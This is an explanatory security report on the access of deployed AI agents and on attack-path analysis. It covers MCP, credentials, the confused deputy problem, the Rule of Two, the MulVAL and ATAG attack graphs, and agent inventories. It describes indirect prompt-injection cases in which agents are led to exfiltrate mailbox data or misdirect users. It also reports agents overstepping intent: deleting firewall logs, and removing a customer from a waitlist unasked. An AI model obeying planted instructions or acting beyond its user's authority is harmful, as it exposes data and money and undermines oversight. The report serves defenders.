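# What deployed AI agents can reach and how an attacker could chain that access

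## What an AI agent can reach and how access becomes a path

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps. While a chatbot drafts a reply to a customer for a person to act on, an agent can look up the order, decide on a refund, issue it and send the email. Organisations connect agents to document stores, databases, payment systems and source code, and each connection adds something the agent can read, change or trigger. Anyone who influences the agent may be able to influence those things too. Security teams therefore keep inventories of agents and their access, and use attack-path analysis, which traces the steps from something an attacker controls to something the organisation wants to protect.

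### Agents, tools and credentials

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, lists the parts of an agent: a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A designer sets the agent's goal and the triggers it should act on, such as an incoming email. The agent then runs without continuous human intervention, and some agents create sub-agents for parts of the job.

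A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. To use one, the model writes a request that names the tool and fills in the details. Ordinary software then runs the request, so what the agent can do depends on the software and credentials behind each tool. The result comes back as text, which the model reads before choosing its next step, so each result can change what the agent does next.

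Agents access many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes its three roles. The host is the application that contains the model. A client inside the host manages each connection to an MCP server, which provides tools, data and reusable prompts. The host gives the model every tool's name, description and input format, and the model chooses a tool based on that free text. One server can serve many agents, and one agent can use servers from several suppliers.

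Developers were downloading the standard's main software libraries close to half a billion times a month when the project behind it, Model Context Protocol (2026), released a revision in July 2026. Under the revision, every request over HTTP carries the name of the tool in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without opening the message. But this does not let the gateway monitor what the server then does with its own credentials.

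Those credentials take several forms. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests to a service. An OAuth grant is permission for one application to act in another, as when an employee lets a scheduling assistant read a calendar. The assistant receives a token, usually with limits on what it may do. A service account belongs to software instead of a person. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an API key does not prove who is calling. Anyone who holds the key can use it, typically across everything the service offers. OAuth tokens can be more limited, but anyone who obtains a long-lived token can use it too.

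Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server to reject any token not meant for it and forbids it to pass a client's token to another service. If the server needs data from another service, it must use a separate token. An agent's access to data can therefore depend on two credentials, one for the server and one for the system behind it, and an inventory that records only the agent's own credential will miss the second.

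An agent's acting identity is the account whose permissions apply when it acts, which may not be the account of the person who made the request. Fisher and Galluzzo describe employees handing agents their own passwords, and agents that run on a laptop under the owner's login. The target system then records the agent's actions as the employee's. When an agent uses a shared service account instead, a person with few rights can trigger actions that require many. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere in the file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it and nothing checks the requester's permissions.

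### Four meanings of "access"

An agent's "access" can mean its configured tools, the permissions of its acting identity, its full reach, or its record of use. *Insufficient Understanding of Agent Reachable Graph*, from the security vendor Pillar Security, describes an invoice-processing agent that can reach the human resources database through an MCP server it shares with other systems. Nobody mapped this route when building the agent. The table adds invented details to this example to show how the four meanings differ.

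| | What it covers | Where a defender looks | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configured tools | Functions the agent can call | Agent settings and the tool lists of its MCP servers | Read an invoice, look up a supplier, schedule a payment |
| Permissions | What the acting identity may do in each system | Access settings in the identity provider and each application | Read and edit every supplier record |
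| Reach | Everything the agent can read, change or trigger, directly or through other identities, workflows and agents | A map that joins settings, credentials and downstream connections | Supplier records, payments and the human resources database |
| Use | What the agent has done | Logs of tool calls and of the target systems | Read invoices and scheduled payments; never touched personnel data |

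The differences between an agent's tools and its account's permissions matter more than either list alone. Even a short tool list can give an agent broad access, because one tool that runs arbitrary commands lets it use every permission its account holds on that machine. An agent can't use a permission that none of its current tools use, but it could if someone added a tool that uses it. Someone who stole the credential could also use that permission directly, without going through the agent.

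An agent's reach can also extend beyond the permissions of the account it runs under. Suppose the invoice agent marks a supplier as approved, and a payment workflow running under a different account pays approved suppliers automatically. The agent can then cause a payment even though it has no permission to release money. Trust between agents has the same effect. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the trusted agent can spread to the agent that trusts it.

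Use is the easiest of the four to mistake for a limit on what an agent can reach. If a year of logs shows that the invoice agent never opened a personnel file, that means only that nothing has led it to open one yet. Trimming permissions to match past use is a sensible habit, but it doesn't settle how to set the least privilege an agent needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) puts that question to industry and leaves it open.

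An agent can exceed what its user intended even without an attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant in a gym-booking system. While trying to get its user into a class, the assistant booked outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. The assistant's access already allowed it to change another customer's place in the queue.

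### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content an agent reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate doesn't need an account on the recruiter's system, because the system fetches the text and feeds it to the model. Security writers call this indirect prompt injection. It differs from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker has prohibited.

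The weakness arises because a language model predicts what comes next from a single sequence of tokens that contains both its instructions and the document it is reading. A database engine can keep a command separate from its data, and programmers use that separation to stop SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection because he saw the same underlying problem in both. David C thinks the comparison has become dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix, which leads people to expect one for prompt injection too. The available measures (training models to rank instructions above data, marking which text is data, filtering out suspicious phrases) only lower the odds that an attack works.

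Anyone analysing access should therefore assume that some injections will succeed and examine what could follow. In the worst case, according to David C, an injection gives an attacker direct access to the agent's tools and APIs. The potential damage then depends on what the agent can reach, so hard limits on what the system can do are more dependable than trying to block every malicious sentence.

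David C describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to a case from the 1970s that Hardy recounted in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler that customers could run, naming a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it a licence to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave that name for the debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write to the directory, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

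A confused deputy, then, is a program that has some authority and is led into using it by someone who lacks that authority. No component in Hardy's story malfunctioned. The compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file. The customer had none for the billing records, so the request to write output there would have failed.

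Agents are in the same position as the compiler, on a larger scale. The agent that deleted the firewall logs is a confused deputy, and someone confused it with a plain request. Prompt injection lets people who cannot address the agent do the same. David C passes on a rule close to Hardy's remedy, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. An agent reading mail from strangers would then hold only a stranger's privileges. The rule is sound, but it would make email agents less useful, since most people who want one want it to read strangers' mail and act on it.

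### How acceptable permissions combine

Suppose an email assistant can read incoming messages, search the user's mailbox and send replies. A reviewer who considers each permission alone will probably approve all three, because an email assistant needs them. An attacker then sends a message that contains instructions. The assistant reads the message, searches the mailbox for what the instructions describe and sends the result to the attacker, using only the permissions it was given.

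Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Outbound channels are easy to overlook. Any web request a tool can make, even to load an image, can carry data out, and so can a link that the user clicks. Willison thinks MCP makes the combination more likely because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Even if each supplier has secured its own tool properly, it can't control what else a customer connects.

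Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the observation into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision. The rule is broader than Willison's version because it includes changes of state. An attacker who cannot extract data may still get the agent to delete a record or approve a payment. Removing any one property breaks the route. For example, the email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment that holds no private data, or send to new addresses only after a person checks the draft.

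Meta acknowledges that some useful agents will not fit the rule, and that a person who clicks through every warning isn't supervising the agent. Similarly, Fisher and Galluzzo say that people learn to grant approval by reflex when agents ask for it too often.

The rule also needs to be applied across connected agents and sessions. An agent that reads web pages but has no private data may pass its findings to a second agent that does have private data. Each agent satisfies the rule alone, but together they have all three properties. Memory can connect sessions in the same way. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document retrieved during a routine search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. A defender who checks tool lists one agent and one session at a time will therefore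 approve unsafe combinations. Attack graphs, which model many possible routes at once, are one way to check what the agents and sessions can reach together.

### Three questions for defenders

A security leader needs to know what the organisation's agents can reach and how an attacker would move through that access. They also need to know whether, as people in the organisation grow more confident that agents will do their assigned work correctly, the organisation can show correspondingly more about which agents it has, what they can reach and what they did.

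Owners tend to trust an agent with more once it handles routine work well, but good routine work is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a hostile document. Monitoring what an agent does takes deliberate effort, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists several obstacles: tools may act outside the boundary that the organisation monitors, logs grow long and repetitive, and chains of delegation between agents hide who started what. When an attacker works through a trusted agent, the organisation can have complete records of the attack and see nothing wrong in them, because the agent's account was authorised to do everything it did.

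Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions about what agents can reach and how an attacker could chain that access. A formal model can prove that a route exists if its assumptions match the real system. Inventories list only the agents and connections that somebody declared or a scanner found. Identity maps show which accounts and grants link one system to another, but not whether anyone could exploit the link. Code analysis can find a route inside a program, and a controlled attack can show that it works against a particular model in a particular set-up. Measurements of public tools show how common a weakness is among tools that anyone can download, which may differ from what companies run. An incident proves that a route worked at least once, but not how often it works. Chu notes that the usual literature searches leave out conference talks, vendor advisories and reports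 from teams hired to attack systems. Surveys of security leaders record what respondents believe about their organisations, so they are good evidence of confidence but poor evidence of what agents can reach. An organisation can establish its own exposure only by comparing its records with its live systems and testing the routes between those systems, and the results apply to that organisation alone.

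## Attack graphs and the theory of chained access

In the attack graphs that researchers have adapted for agents, each node is a condition that may hold, such as "the support agent reads an outsider's text" or "the outsider has the customer list". Edges link conditions to whatever they make possible. A condition is reachable if an attacker can bring it about from their starting position in any number of steps.

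Most steps need several conditions at once. Stealing a document through an agent, for example, requires all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. An attacker may also have several ways to reach the same result, any one of which is enough. Attack graphs therefore use "and" nodes for steps that need every condition and "or" nodes for results with alternative causes.

A cut is a set of edges whose removal breaks every path to what the defender wants to protect. Meta's Rule of Two is one way to make such a cut. Removing an edge that several paths share breaks all of them, but the defender has to break paths with no shared edges separately.

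*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) works out which sets of conditions a defender could remove to block destructive sabotage across a fleet of agents. The sabotage can follow three families of paths, which all need the same six conditions, including that the software around the model allows the harmful action and that a valuable target lies within its scope. Removing any one of the six stops the sabotage. The conditions that govern how the attack spreads differ between the families, so a defender who works on those instead has to remove two or three together.

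### How MulVAL derives an attack

The method is older than AI agents. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a program that works out how an attacker could move through a company network. The program's input is a list of facts in Datalog, a simple logic language. One fact might be that the internet can reach the web server on port 80, and another that the web server's software has a known flaw. Most of these facts come from vulnerability scanners and firewall settings.

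MulVAL also has a fixed set of rules. Under one of them, an attacker can run code with a service's privileges if they can reach the service and it has a flaw that outsiders can exploit. Each conclusion becomes a new fact that other rules can use. After deriving all the access an attacker could gain, the program compares it with a policy stating who may have which data and reports any access the policy doesn't allow.

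Ou and colleagues traced one attack on a simulated network. The attacker exploits a flaw to take over the web server, which is allowed to connect to a file server, and then exploits a second flaw there. The file server holds programs that employees run from their workstations, so the attacker alters one. When an employee runs it, the attacker gains control of the workstation and access to the project plan stored on it. Only two of these steps needed a software flaw, and the others used normal behaviour, such as machines sharing files and a person starting a program. Attacks through agents rely even more on normal behaviour, because the agent is supposed to read messages and call tools.

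In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) turned these derivations into graphs. Their "logical attack graph" has a node for each input fact, each derived fact and each use of a rule. A rule node is an "and" node because all its conditions must hold, and a derived fact is an "or" node because any of several rules might produce it. An administrator can trace back from the attacker's goal to the settings that made it possible.

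Earlier tools built attack graphs in which each node was a snapshot of the whole network. When Ou and colleagues ran one of these tools on 10 machines with five flaws each, it took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. A logical attack graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines, and Ou and colleagues built one for 1,000 fully connected machines on an ordinary PC.

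This efficiency depends on the assumption that an attacker never has to give up one gain to make another. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) made this assumption explicit. The assumption lets the analysis accumulate gains without tracking the order of events, and it mostly holds for agents, since an attacker who has copied a file keeps it. But it can overstate the danger when an agent's memory is wiped between tasks, because a planted instruction may disappear before the agent gets the access needed to carry it out.

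### How ATAG adds agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) keeps MulVAL's engine and adds new facts and rules for multi-agent applications. The facts record which agent takes the user's request, which one produces the final output and which tools each agent can call. When two agents communicate directly, a fact can specify whether the channel is short-term memory, long-term memory or one agent's output becoming the next one's input. Separate types of fact cover information exchanged between agents through a shared store and contact with outside systems such as websites and mail servers. Other facts give the model behind each agent, the model's known weaknesses and any missing safeguard, such as input filtering.

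Under one set of rules, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes the user's input, runs on a model with a particular weakness and lacks input filtering. A second agent that receives messages from the first is then vulnerable to "excessive agency", or acting beyond its job, if its own model has a matching weakness and it can reach the internet. A third agent can pass the resulting misinformation to the user.

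MulVAL could draw on public databases of software flaws, but Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent for language models, so they started one. Each record lists an attack, the exact model version, the type of tool involved and whether the agent can read or write with it. It also gives the harm and, where known, the success rate. One record, for example, gives a 64% success rate for an attack that plants a poisoned file in the document store of a small Llama 3 model. The database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, based on three papers and the team's own attacks. That is too little data to judge a company's agents with much confidence, and a record may no longer apply once the model behind an agent changes.

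ATAG finds paths by starting from every step that needs only input facts and extending each path with every step that the latest result allows, until the path reaches a final goal. It scores a step by multiplying the scores of its conditions, using the published success rates for model weaknesses. If several steps lead to the same result, it takes the highest score. It then sorts the paths by risk. ATAG also scores each agent by multiplying the agent's number of connections by the success rate of known attacks on its model.

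Gandhi and colleagues tried this on two applications, both running on GPT-4o-mini. The first was a trip planner with three agents working in sequence. Text inserted into the travel request sent the research agent to a malicious web page, and hidden text on that page made the last agent send the traveller to a place the attacker had chosen. In the graph, adding input filtering to the first agent removes the only path. But filters only lower the odds that an injection works, as David C points out, so the graph represents a partial defence as a complete one.

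The second application answered email. An orchestrator assigned work to agents that fetched messages, sorted them, ranked them and drafted replies. The attacker knew nothing about this structure and first sent test messages to see which got answers. Another message got the sorting agent to include its own instructions in its output, which the drafting agent emailed to the attacker. A final message got the drafting agent to search the mailbox for sensitive emails and send back what it found.

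ATAG's graph includes both leaks, but it starts with an injection into the orchestrator, which takes the user's request. The hostile text actually arrived by email. A defender who filtered only the user's requests would remove the path from the graph but leave the email path open.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. Because they had written the rules to describe those attacks, the result shows that the notation can express them, not that the tool would find an attack its users hadn't already thought of. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes ATAG as automating the discovery of paths from unstructured data, but Gandhi and colleagues call it semi-automated. The paths it finds depend on the application description and rules people give it.

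### Permissions as a graph

MulVAL and ATAG model what an attacker could do, while *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) models what each party is allowed to do. It uses a graph G = (S, R), where S is the set of "sources", which includes users, tools, files, databases and the agent itself. R is a set of ordered pairs, and a pair (a, b) means that a may access or influence b.

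In this notation, a confused deputy can occur where a user has no edge to a resource but the agent acting for them does. Suppose an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. R has an edge to the human resources database from the agent, but not from the employee. If the agent answers, the employee has reached the data in two steps, each of which somebody permitted. Permissions don't pass along a chain as access does, so a defender can look for pairs connected by a path but not by a direct permission.

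Siu and colleagues call an action secure if it meets four conditions:

- **Task alignment:** the agent is pursuing a permitted objective that the user set.
- **Action alignment:** the particular action serves that objective.
- **Source authorization:** the instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source.
- **Data isolation:** R has an edge from every origin of the information to every place the agent sends it.

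Data isolation would stop a customer service agent from mentioning one customer's balance to another. But checking that data is isolated would require tracing each piece of information through the model, which nobody can yet do reliably. Siu and colleagues therefore define ideal functions, called oracles, to specify what a real defence would have to approximate.

Their combined formula also has a gap. It accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's task, but action alignment already requires every action to serve that task, so the source condition never rejects anything the formula would otherwise accept. In one of their examples, a recipe website tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. They class this as a violation of source authorization, yet it passes the formula's source condition.

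The framework covers one agent working for one user. Siu and colleagues leave open how permissions should carry over when an agent delegates work, and how to handle harm that builds up across actions. For example, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a repository and later make the repository public, and each action would look acceptable when checked alone.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping an authority graph, which records who delegated which powers to whom, and a provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can go. A tool belongs in both because an agent needs authority to call it and the text it returns may be hostile. In a prompt injection attack, content moves through the provenance graph until it reaches an agent whose authority the attacker wants to use.

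### An invented example: the support agent

At an invented company, a support agent reads a mailbox that anyone can write to. It acts with the permissions of an employee who can open a finance folder and a customer database, and it can send email. It can also start a refund workflow, which has its own stored connection to the payment system.

An outsider's email can therefore lead the agent to read the folder or the database and email the contents to the outsider, or to start a refund that the outsider isn't owed. We assume that the agent follows a planted instruction in 20% of attempts and then carries out all of it, and that an approval step stops half of the refunds.

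One attempt then leaks data with probability 0.2 and reaches payments with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, and the chance of reaching payments at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

The chance that the agent both reads the data and sends it is 0.2, because the same injection causes both steps. Once the agent has followed the instruction and read the folder, the chance that it also sends the contents is 1 under the assumptions above. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.2 to get 0.04 would be right only if the attacker needed two separate injections, each with an independent 20% chance of working. For the refund, multiplying by 0.5 is correct because that is the chance that a refund passes the approval step once it gets there.

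Treating linked events as independent can also make the risk look too high. Homer, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs*, give an example in which an attacker must succeed at one step and then at any one of five others. Each step has a 0.5 probability of success. The attacker's overall chance is 0.48, but treating the five paths as independent gives 0.76, because it counts the first step as five separate chances.

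ATAG's scoring errs in the other direction. In its rules for the email application, the final data leak depends on several earlier results, each of which depends on the injection into the orchestrator, so ATAG counts that injection four times when it multiplies the scores. If the injection had a score of 0.5 and everything else were certain, the leak would score about 0.06 instead of 0.5.

There are three repairs to compare. The first isolates the mailbox by having a separate agent with no tools read outside mail and fill in a form with fixed choices. The support agent sees only the form. The second replaces the employee's credentials with an account that can open only the customer record for the current ticket. The third tightens refund approval so that it stops nine in ten bad refunds.

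| Repair | Leak of the finance folder: one attempt / ten | Unauthorised refund: one attempt / ten | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 / 0.89 | 0.1 / 0.65 | Both routes |
| Isolate the mailbox | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Any other way for outside text to reach the agent |
| Replace the credentials | 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 0.65 | Refunds, and leaks of single customer records |
| Tighten approval | 0.2 / 0.89 | 0.02 / 0.18 | All the data leaks |

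Isolating the mailbox is the only one of the three measures that blocks both routes. It also reduces the agent's usefulness the most, because a support agent that sees only a form can't deal with an unusual complaint. If the form has a free-text box, the outsider can plant the instruction there instead.

Replacing the credentials doesn't protect payments, because the refund workflow uses its own connection. A team that looked only at the identity the agent acts under could easily think it had fixed both problems. Tighter approval still lets some bad refunds through, so it isn't strictly a cut. For a company that needs its agent to read customers' emails, I would combine new credentials with tighter approval and accept the remaining risk.

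### Testing the theory

An attack graph can only contain edges that somebody knows about. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, measured how much this affects MulVAL. They gave MulVAL vulnerability scans and network details for 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations. Two teams of Swedish security specialists then attacked the machines for two days and took full control of 40.

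The teams took full control of 6 of the 80 machines (8%) that MulVAL had classed as open to full control, and 34 of the other 119 (29%), which it had classed as safe. The scanner had missed the flaws used against all 34. Adding those flaws by hand corrected the prediction for only 7 of them, because MulVAL also modeled remote attacks as giving the intruder limited privileges when they gave full control. With both errors fixed, MulVAL predicted all 40 takeovers.

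The networks were unusually vulnerable, and a machine that wasn't compromised in two days might have been on the third, so the 8% figure is poor evidence of whether those paths were real. The 34 takeovers are harder to dismiss. They show that finding no path is weak evidence of safety when the scan is incomplete.

Agents add another kind of unknown edge. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the sequence of tool calls isn't fixed in advance, because the model chooses each call from a context that may include hostile text. A graph based on past calls will therefore miss combinations the agent hasn't tried yet. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a graph that grows as the agent works, with a new node for each tool call. Such a graph is useful for stopping a bad call in progress, but for planning ahead, it's safer to assume that an agent under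 an attacker's influence can call any of its tools in any order.

MulVAL, by Ou and colleagues, partly addresses unknown flaws by letting an administrator add hypothetical ones and check whether the network would still be secure. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, checking every possible single flaw took 12 seconds, and checking every pair took 273. A defender could do the same for agents by assuming, one tool at a time, that the inventory has missed a connection. This wouldn't reveal a tool or agent that nobody had listed.

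The probabilities are no more certain than the edges. Homer and colleagues call the chance of exploiting a given flaw "virtually impossible to obtain". In their experiments, they converted difficulty ratings into probabilities of 0.9 for low, 0.6 for medium and 0.2 for high. They argue that clear rules for combining such estimates are still worthwhile because they let people trace an odd result to a bad input or a bad assumption. That's a good reason to do the arithmetic properly, but 0.89 still depends on rough estimates and isn't a forecast.

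For agents, even a measured success rate can mislead, because the model's behaviour varies. A rate of 20% might mean that every attempt has a 20% chance of working, or that one wording in five always works and the others never do. In the second case, an outsider who sends the same email ten times still has a 20% chance of causing a leak, while one who sends ten unrelated wordings has a chance of about 89%. The rate can also change when the supplier updates the model. Refund approvals aren't independent either, since a person who has just caught three suspicious refunds will probably check the fourth more carefully.

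In a large system, a logical attack graph may be compact, but the number of separate paths through it can still grow exponentially. In 2006 Ou and colleagues reported that listing individual paths had become unmanageable on a real network of 20 machines. Sommestad and Sandström's eight networks produced 495,360 paths. ATAG has the same problem because it lists every path to score it, and its published algorithm has no check to stop it from going round a loop. Gandhi and colleagues leave larger systems to future work. A defender who only wants to know whether a target is reachable, or whether a repair cuts it off, doesn't need to list the paths.

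### Does the attacker need to know the graph?

Attackers can look for the routes on a defender's graph, even though outsiders usually can't see an organisation's permissions. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its *Tool Definitions* entry describes attackers finding out which tools an agent has, from which they can work out what actions they could trigger and what else they could reach. According to *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, attackers may read settings files and dashboards or ask the agent itself. *Embedded Knowledge* covers the search for an agent's data sources.

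OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of the threat model for an open-source AI assistant, lists no specific defence against people asking the agent about its tools, and rates the remaining risk as low. Hiding the agent's tool list would offer limited protection. The attacker in ATAG's email case learned enough from watching which messages got replies. An attacker may not need that much, because a planted instruction can state a goal and leave the agent to work out which tools will achieve it. The intruder in a conventional network attack has to find the way from one machine to the next, whereas an agent already has a description of every tool it can call.

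### Ranking repairs without exact probabilities

A defender can often choose between repairs without knowing how likely an attack is. Ou and colleagues found four flaws on the workstations of a real network with seven hundred users. Only one let an outsider in; the other three required an attacker who already had access to the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who did. They patched only the flaw that let outsiders in, avoiding the restarts that the other fixes would have required. *Practical Attack Graph Generation for Network Defense* (2006) similarly advises defenders to start with the weaknesses that give attackers the most access.

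The same reasoning applies to the support agent. Isolating the mailbox closes both routes, replacing the credentials leaves refunds exposed, and tightening approval leaves the data exposed, whether the agent follows planted instructions 2% or 60% of the time. The choice between the last two fixes depends on whether the company is more worried about its data or its money, which the graph doesn't show.

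But rankings can also be wrong. In Sommestad and Sandström's test, MulVAL used no probabilities, yet the machines it classed as safe were compromised more often than the ones it classed as exposed. Leaving out invented probabilities removes one source of error, but the graph can still be missing edges.

Suppose the support agent also reads delivery notes that customers type into their own records, but the graph omits this. Isolating the mailbox no longer closes either route, because an outsider can plant the instruction in a delivery note. The new credentials still protect the finance folder, however the instruction arrives. If the graph instead omitted a tool that could open the folder with its own password, the new credentials would fail, but isolating the mailbox would still work. A defender should therefore place a cut close to the data if the list of entry points may be incomplete, and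 close to the outsider if the list of tools may be.

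## Inventories of agents, data stores, APIs and automated decisions

Drawing an attack graph requires a list of the agents, tools and data that belong in it, and few organisations have a complete one. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, 82% of respondents had found at least one agent or workflow in the past year that their security or IT staff didn't know about. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that the first step has to be a register showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active.

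### How to find agents

The simplest method is to ask each team what it runs. Teams know best what their agents are for, and they may know about connections that no scanner would find. But people leave out whatever they don't think of as an agent or don't think the form covers. NASA listed 18 uses of AI in the US government's inventory in 2024 and 425 in 2025. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman attributed the increase to reporting changes that brought in research projects, and said the agency's actual use hadn't changed much.

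An identity provider, the system that logs employees in to a company's applications, can list agents that have their own accounts. When Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365, its product for managing agents, the product's registry covered agents with an ID in Microsoft's identity provider and agents that administrators chose to register. Microsoft said it would add unregistered agents "soon". An agent that borrows an employee's login or a shared service account has no entry of its own. Futurum Group's *Microsoft Agent 365 Turns Shadow AI Into a Governed Asset Class* distinguishes agents that use a user's delegated access from agents with their own credentials or permissions. A search for agent accounts can easily miss the delegated kind.

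Records of OAuth grants fill part of that gap. An administrator can usually list the outside applications that employees have given access to their mail, calendars and files, along with who approved each one and what it is allowed to do. The list doesn't show which applications are agents. It also misses any agent that logs in with a password or an API key, and any grant that an employee made from a personal account.

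Cloud and software platforms list the agents that customers build on them, often in detail. The agent inventory in Microsoft Defender, a security product, includes each agent's tools, MCP servers, knowledge sources and authentication settings. Microsoft has also begun to import listings from Amazon's and Google's clouds. But a developer can write an agent as an ordinary program that calls a model over the internet, and the cloud provider will list it like any other program. An agent on a laptop can read files and act for its user without using a managed cloud service.

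Companies can scan employees' devices for these local agents. In May 2026, the scans that Microsoft (2026) offered worked only on Windows and detected only OpenClaw, with support planned for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and Claude Code. SecurityBrief Asia reported plans to link each local agent to its device, MCP servers, identities and the cloud resources it can reach, which would make the scans much more useful for tracing attack paths. A scan covers only devices that the company manages, so it would miss a contractor's own laptop. It would probably also miss a recently written script, because scanners look for known products.

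Searching code repositories can find home-made agents, since calls to a model, agent libraries and MCP settings files all contain recognisable text. The search doesn't show whether an agent is running or how many copies exist. It also doesn't show which credentials they use, because operators often supply those when the program starts. It misses agents that staff build by clicking through a web page. Reviewing code changes as developers submit them isn't a reliable substitute. tianpan.co's *Shadow Agents* (2026), an engineering blog post, argues that reviewers look for bugs and security holes, and may not notice that three added lines have crossed a governance boundary. Those lines might remove a step where the model had to wait for a person before calling a tool.

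Network logs record connections to model providers, which can reveal agents that nobody declared. As tianpan.co points out, the logs mainly miss agents inside services the company has already approved, because an agent's traffic looks like the rest of the service's traffic. They also miss models that run on the same machine as the agent, and agents that a software supplier runs in its own cloud on data it already holds.

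A defender who combines these sources has to work out when two entries describe the same agent, which is hard without a stable identifier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) tried to follow uses of AI from the 2024 US inventory into the 2025 one. Some agencies had not given their entries identifiers, so the report matched entries by agency and name, and found matches for a little over 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 uses in the 2024 inventory. Some of the rest had presumably ended and others had been renamed, but it's hard to tell which.

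Mismatches between sources are worth investigating. An OAuth grant that matches no declared agent may belong to an undeclared agent. A declared agent with no account of its own must be using someone else's credentials or none.

### What a record should contain

A defender who finds an agent learns its name and location. To place it in an attack graph, they also need to know what it can do and whose authority it uses. The table shows a record for the invented support agent from the previous section, with some new invented details.

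| Field | Entry for the support agent | What a defender can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer support | Who can decide to switch the agent off |
| Purpose | Answer customers' emails and start refunds | Which access has no good reason, such as the finance folder |
| Acting identity | An employee's account | What else the agent could open with a new tool |
| Tools | Read the mailbox, open files, look up customers, send email, start a refund | Where hostile text can get in and data can get out |
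| Data classes | Customer details, company finances, text from strangers | Whether private data and hostile text meet in one agent |
| Read or write rights | Reads the folder and database; the account can also edit both | Whether an attacker could change data as well as copy it |
| Memory | Notes on each customer, kept for a year | How long a planted instruction could survive |
| Delegation | A refund workflow with its own connection to the payment system | What the agent can cause beyond its own permissions |
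| Approval steps | A person approves refunds; nobody approves emails | Which routes a person could interrupt |
| Logs | Tool calls for 90 days; no prompts | Whether an investigator could reconstruct an attack |
| Retirement date | None | Whether credentials are likely to outlive the agent |

An inventory's entry for an agent's rights should separate what the agent does from what its account allows. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* wanted every agent to have a card that includes "evidence of least privilege", so that agents don't inherit an employee's broad access. A dated copy of the account's actual permissions would count as evidence, but a "least privilege" box ticked by the owner would not.

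Data classifications usually describe how secret the data is. For agents, the inventory also has to list who can write the data, because a public web page may contain no secrets but still include an instruction planted by an attacker.

The log entry should give a retention period, because other rules may not guarantee one. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explained how agencies should decide whether prompts, outputs and audit trails count as federal records. Using AI doesn't automatically create such a record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). An agency that wants its agents' logs for investigations should therefore set its own retention period.

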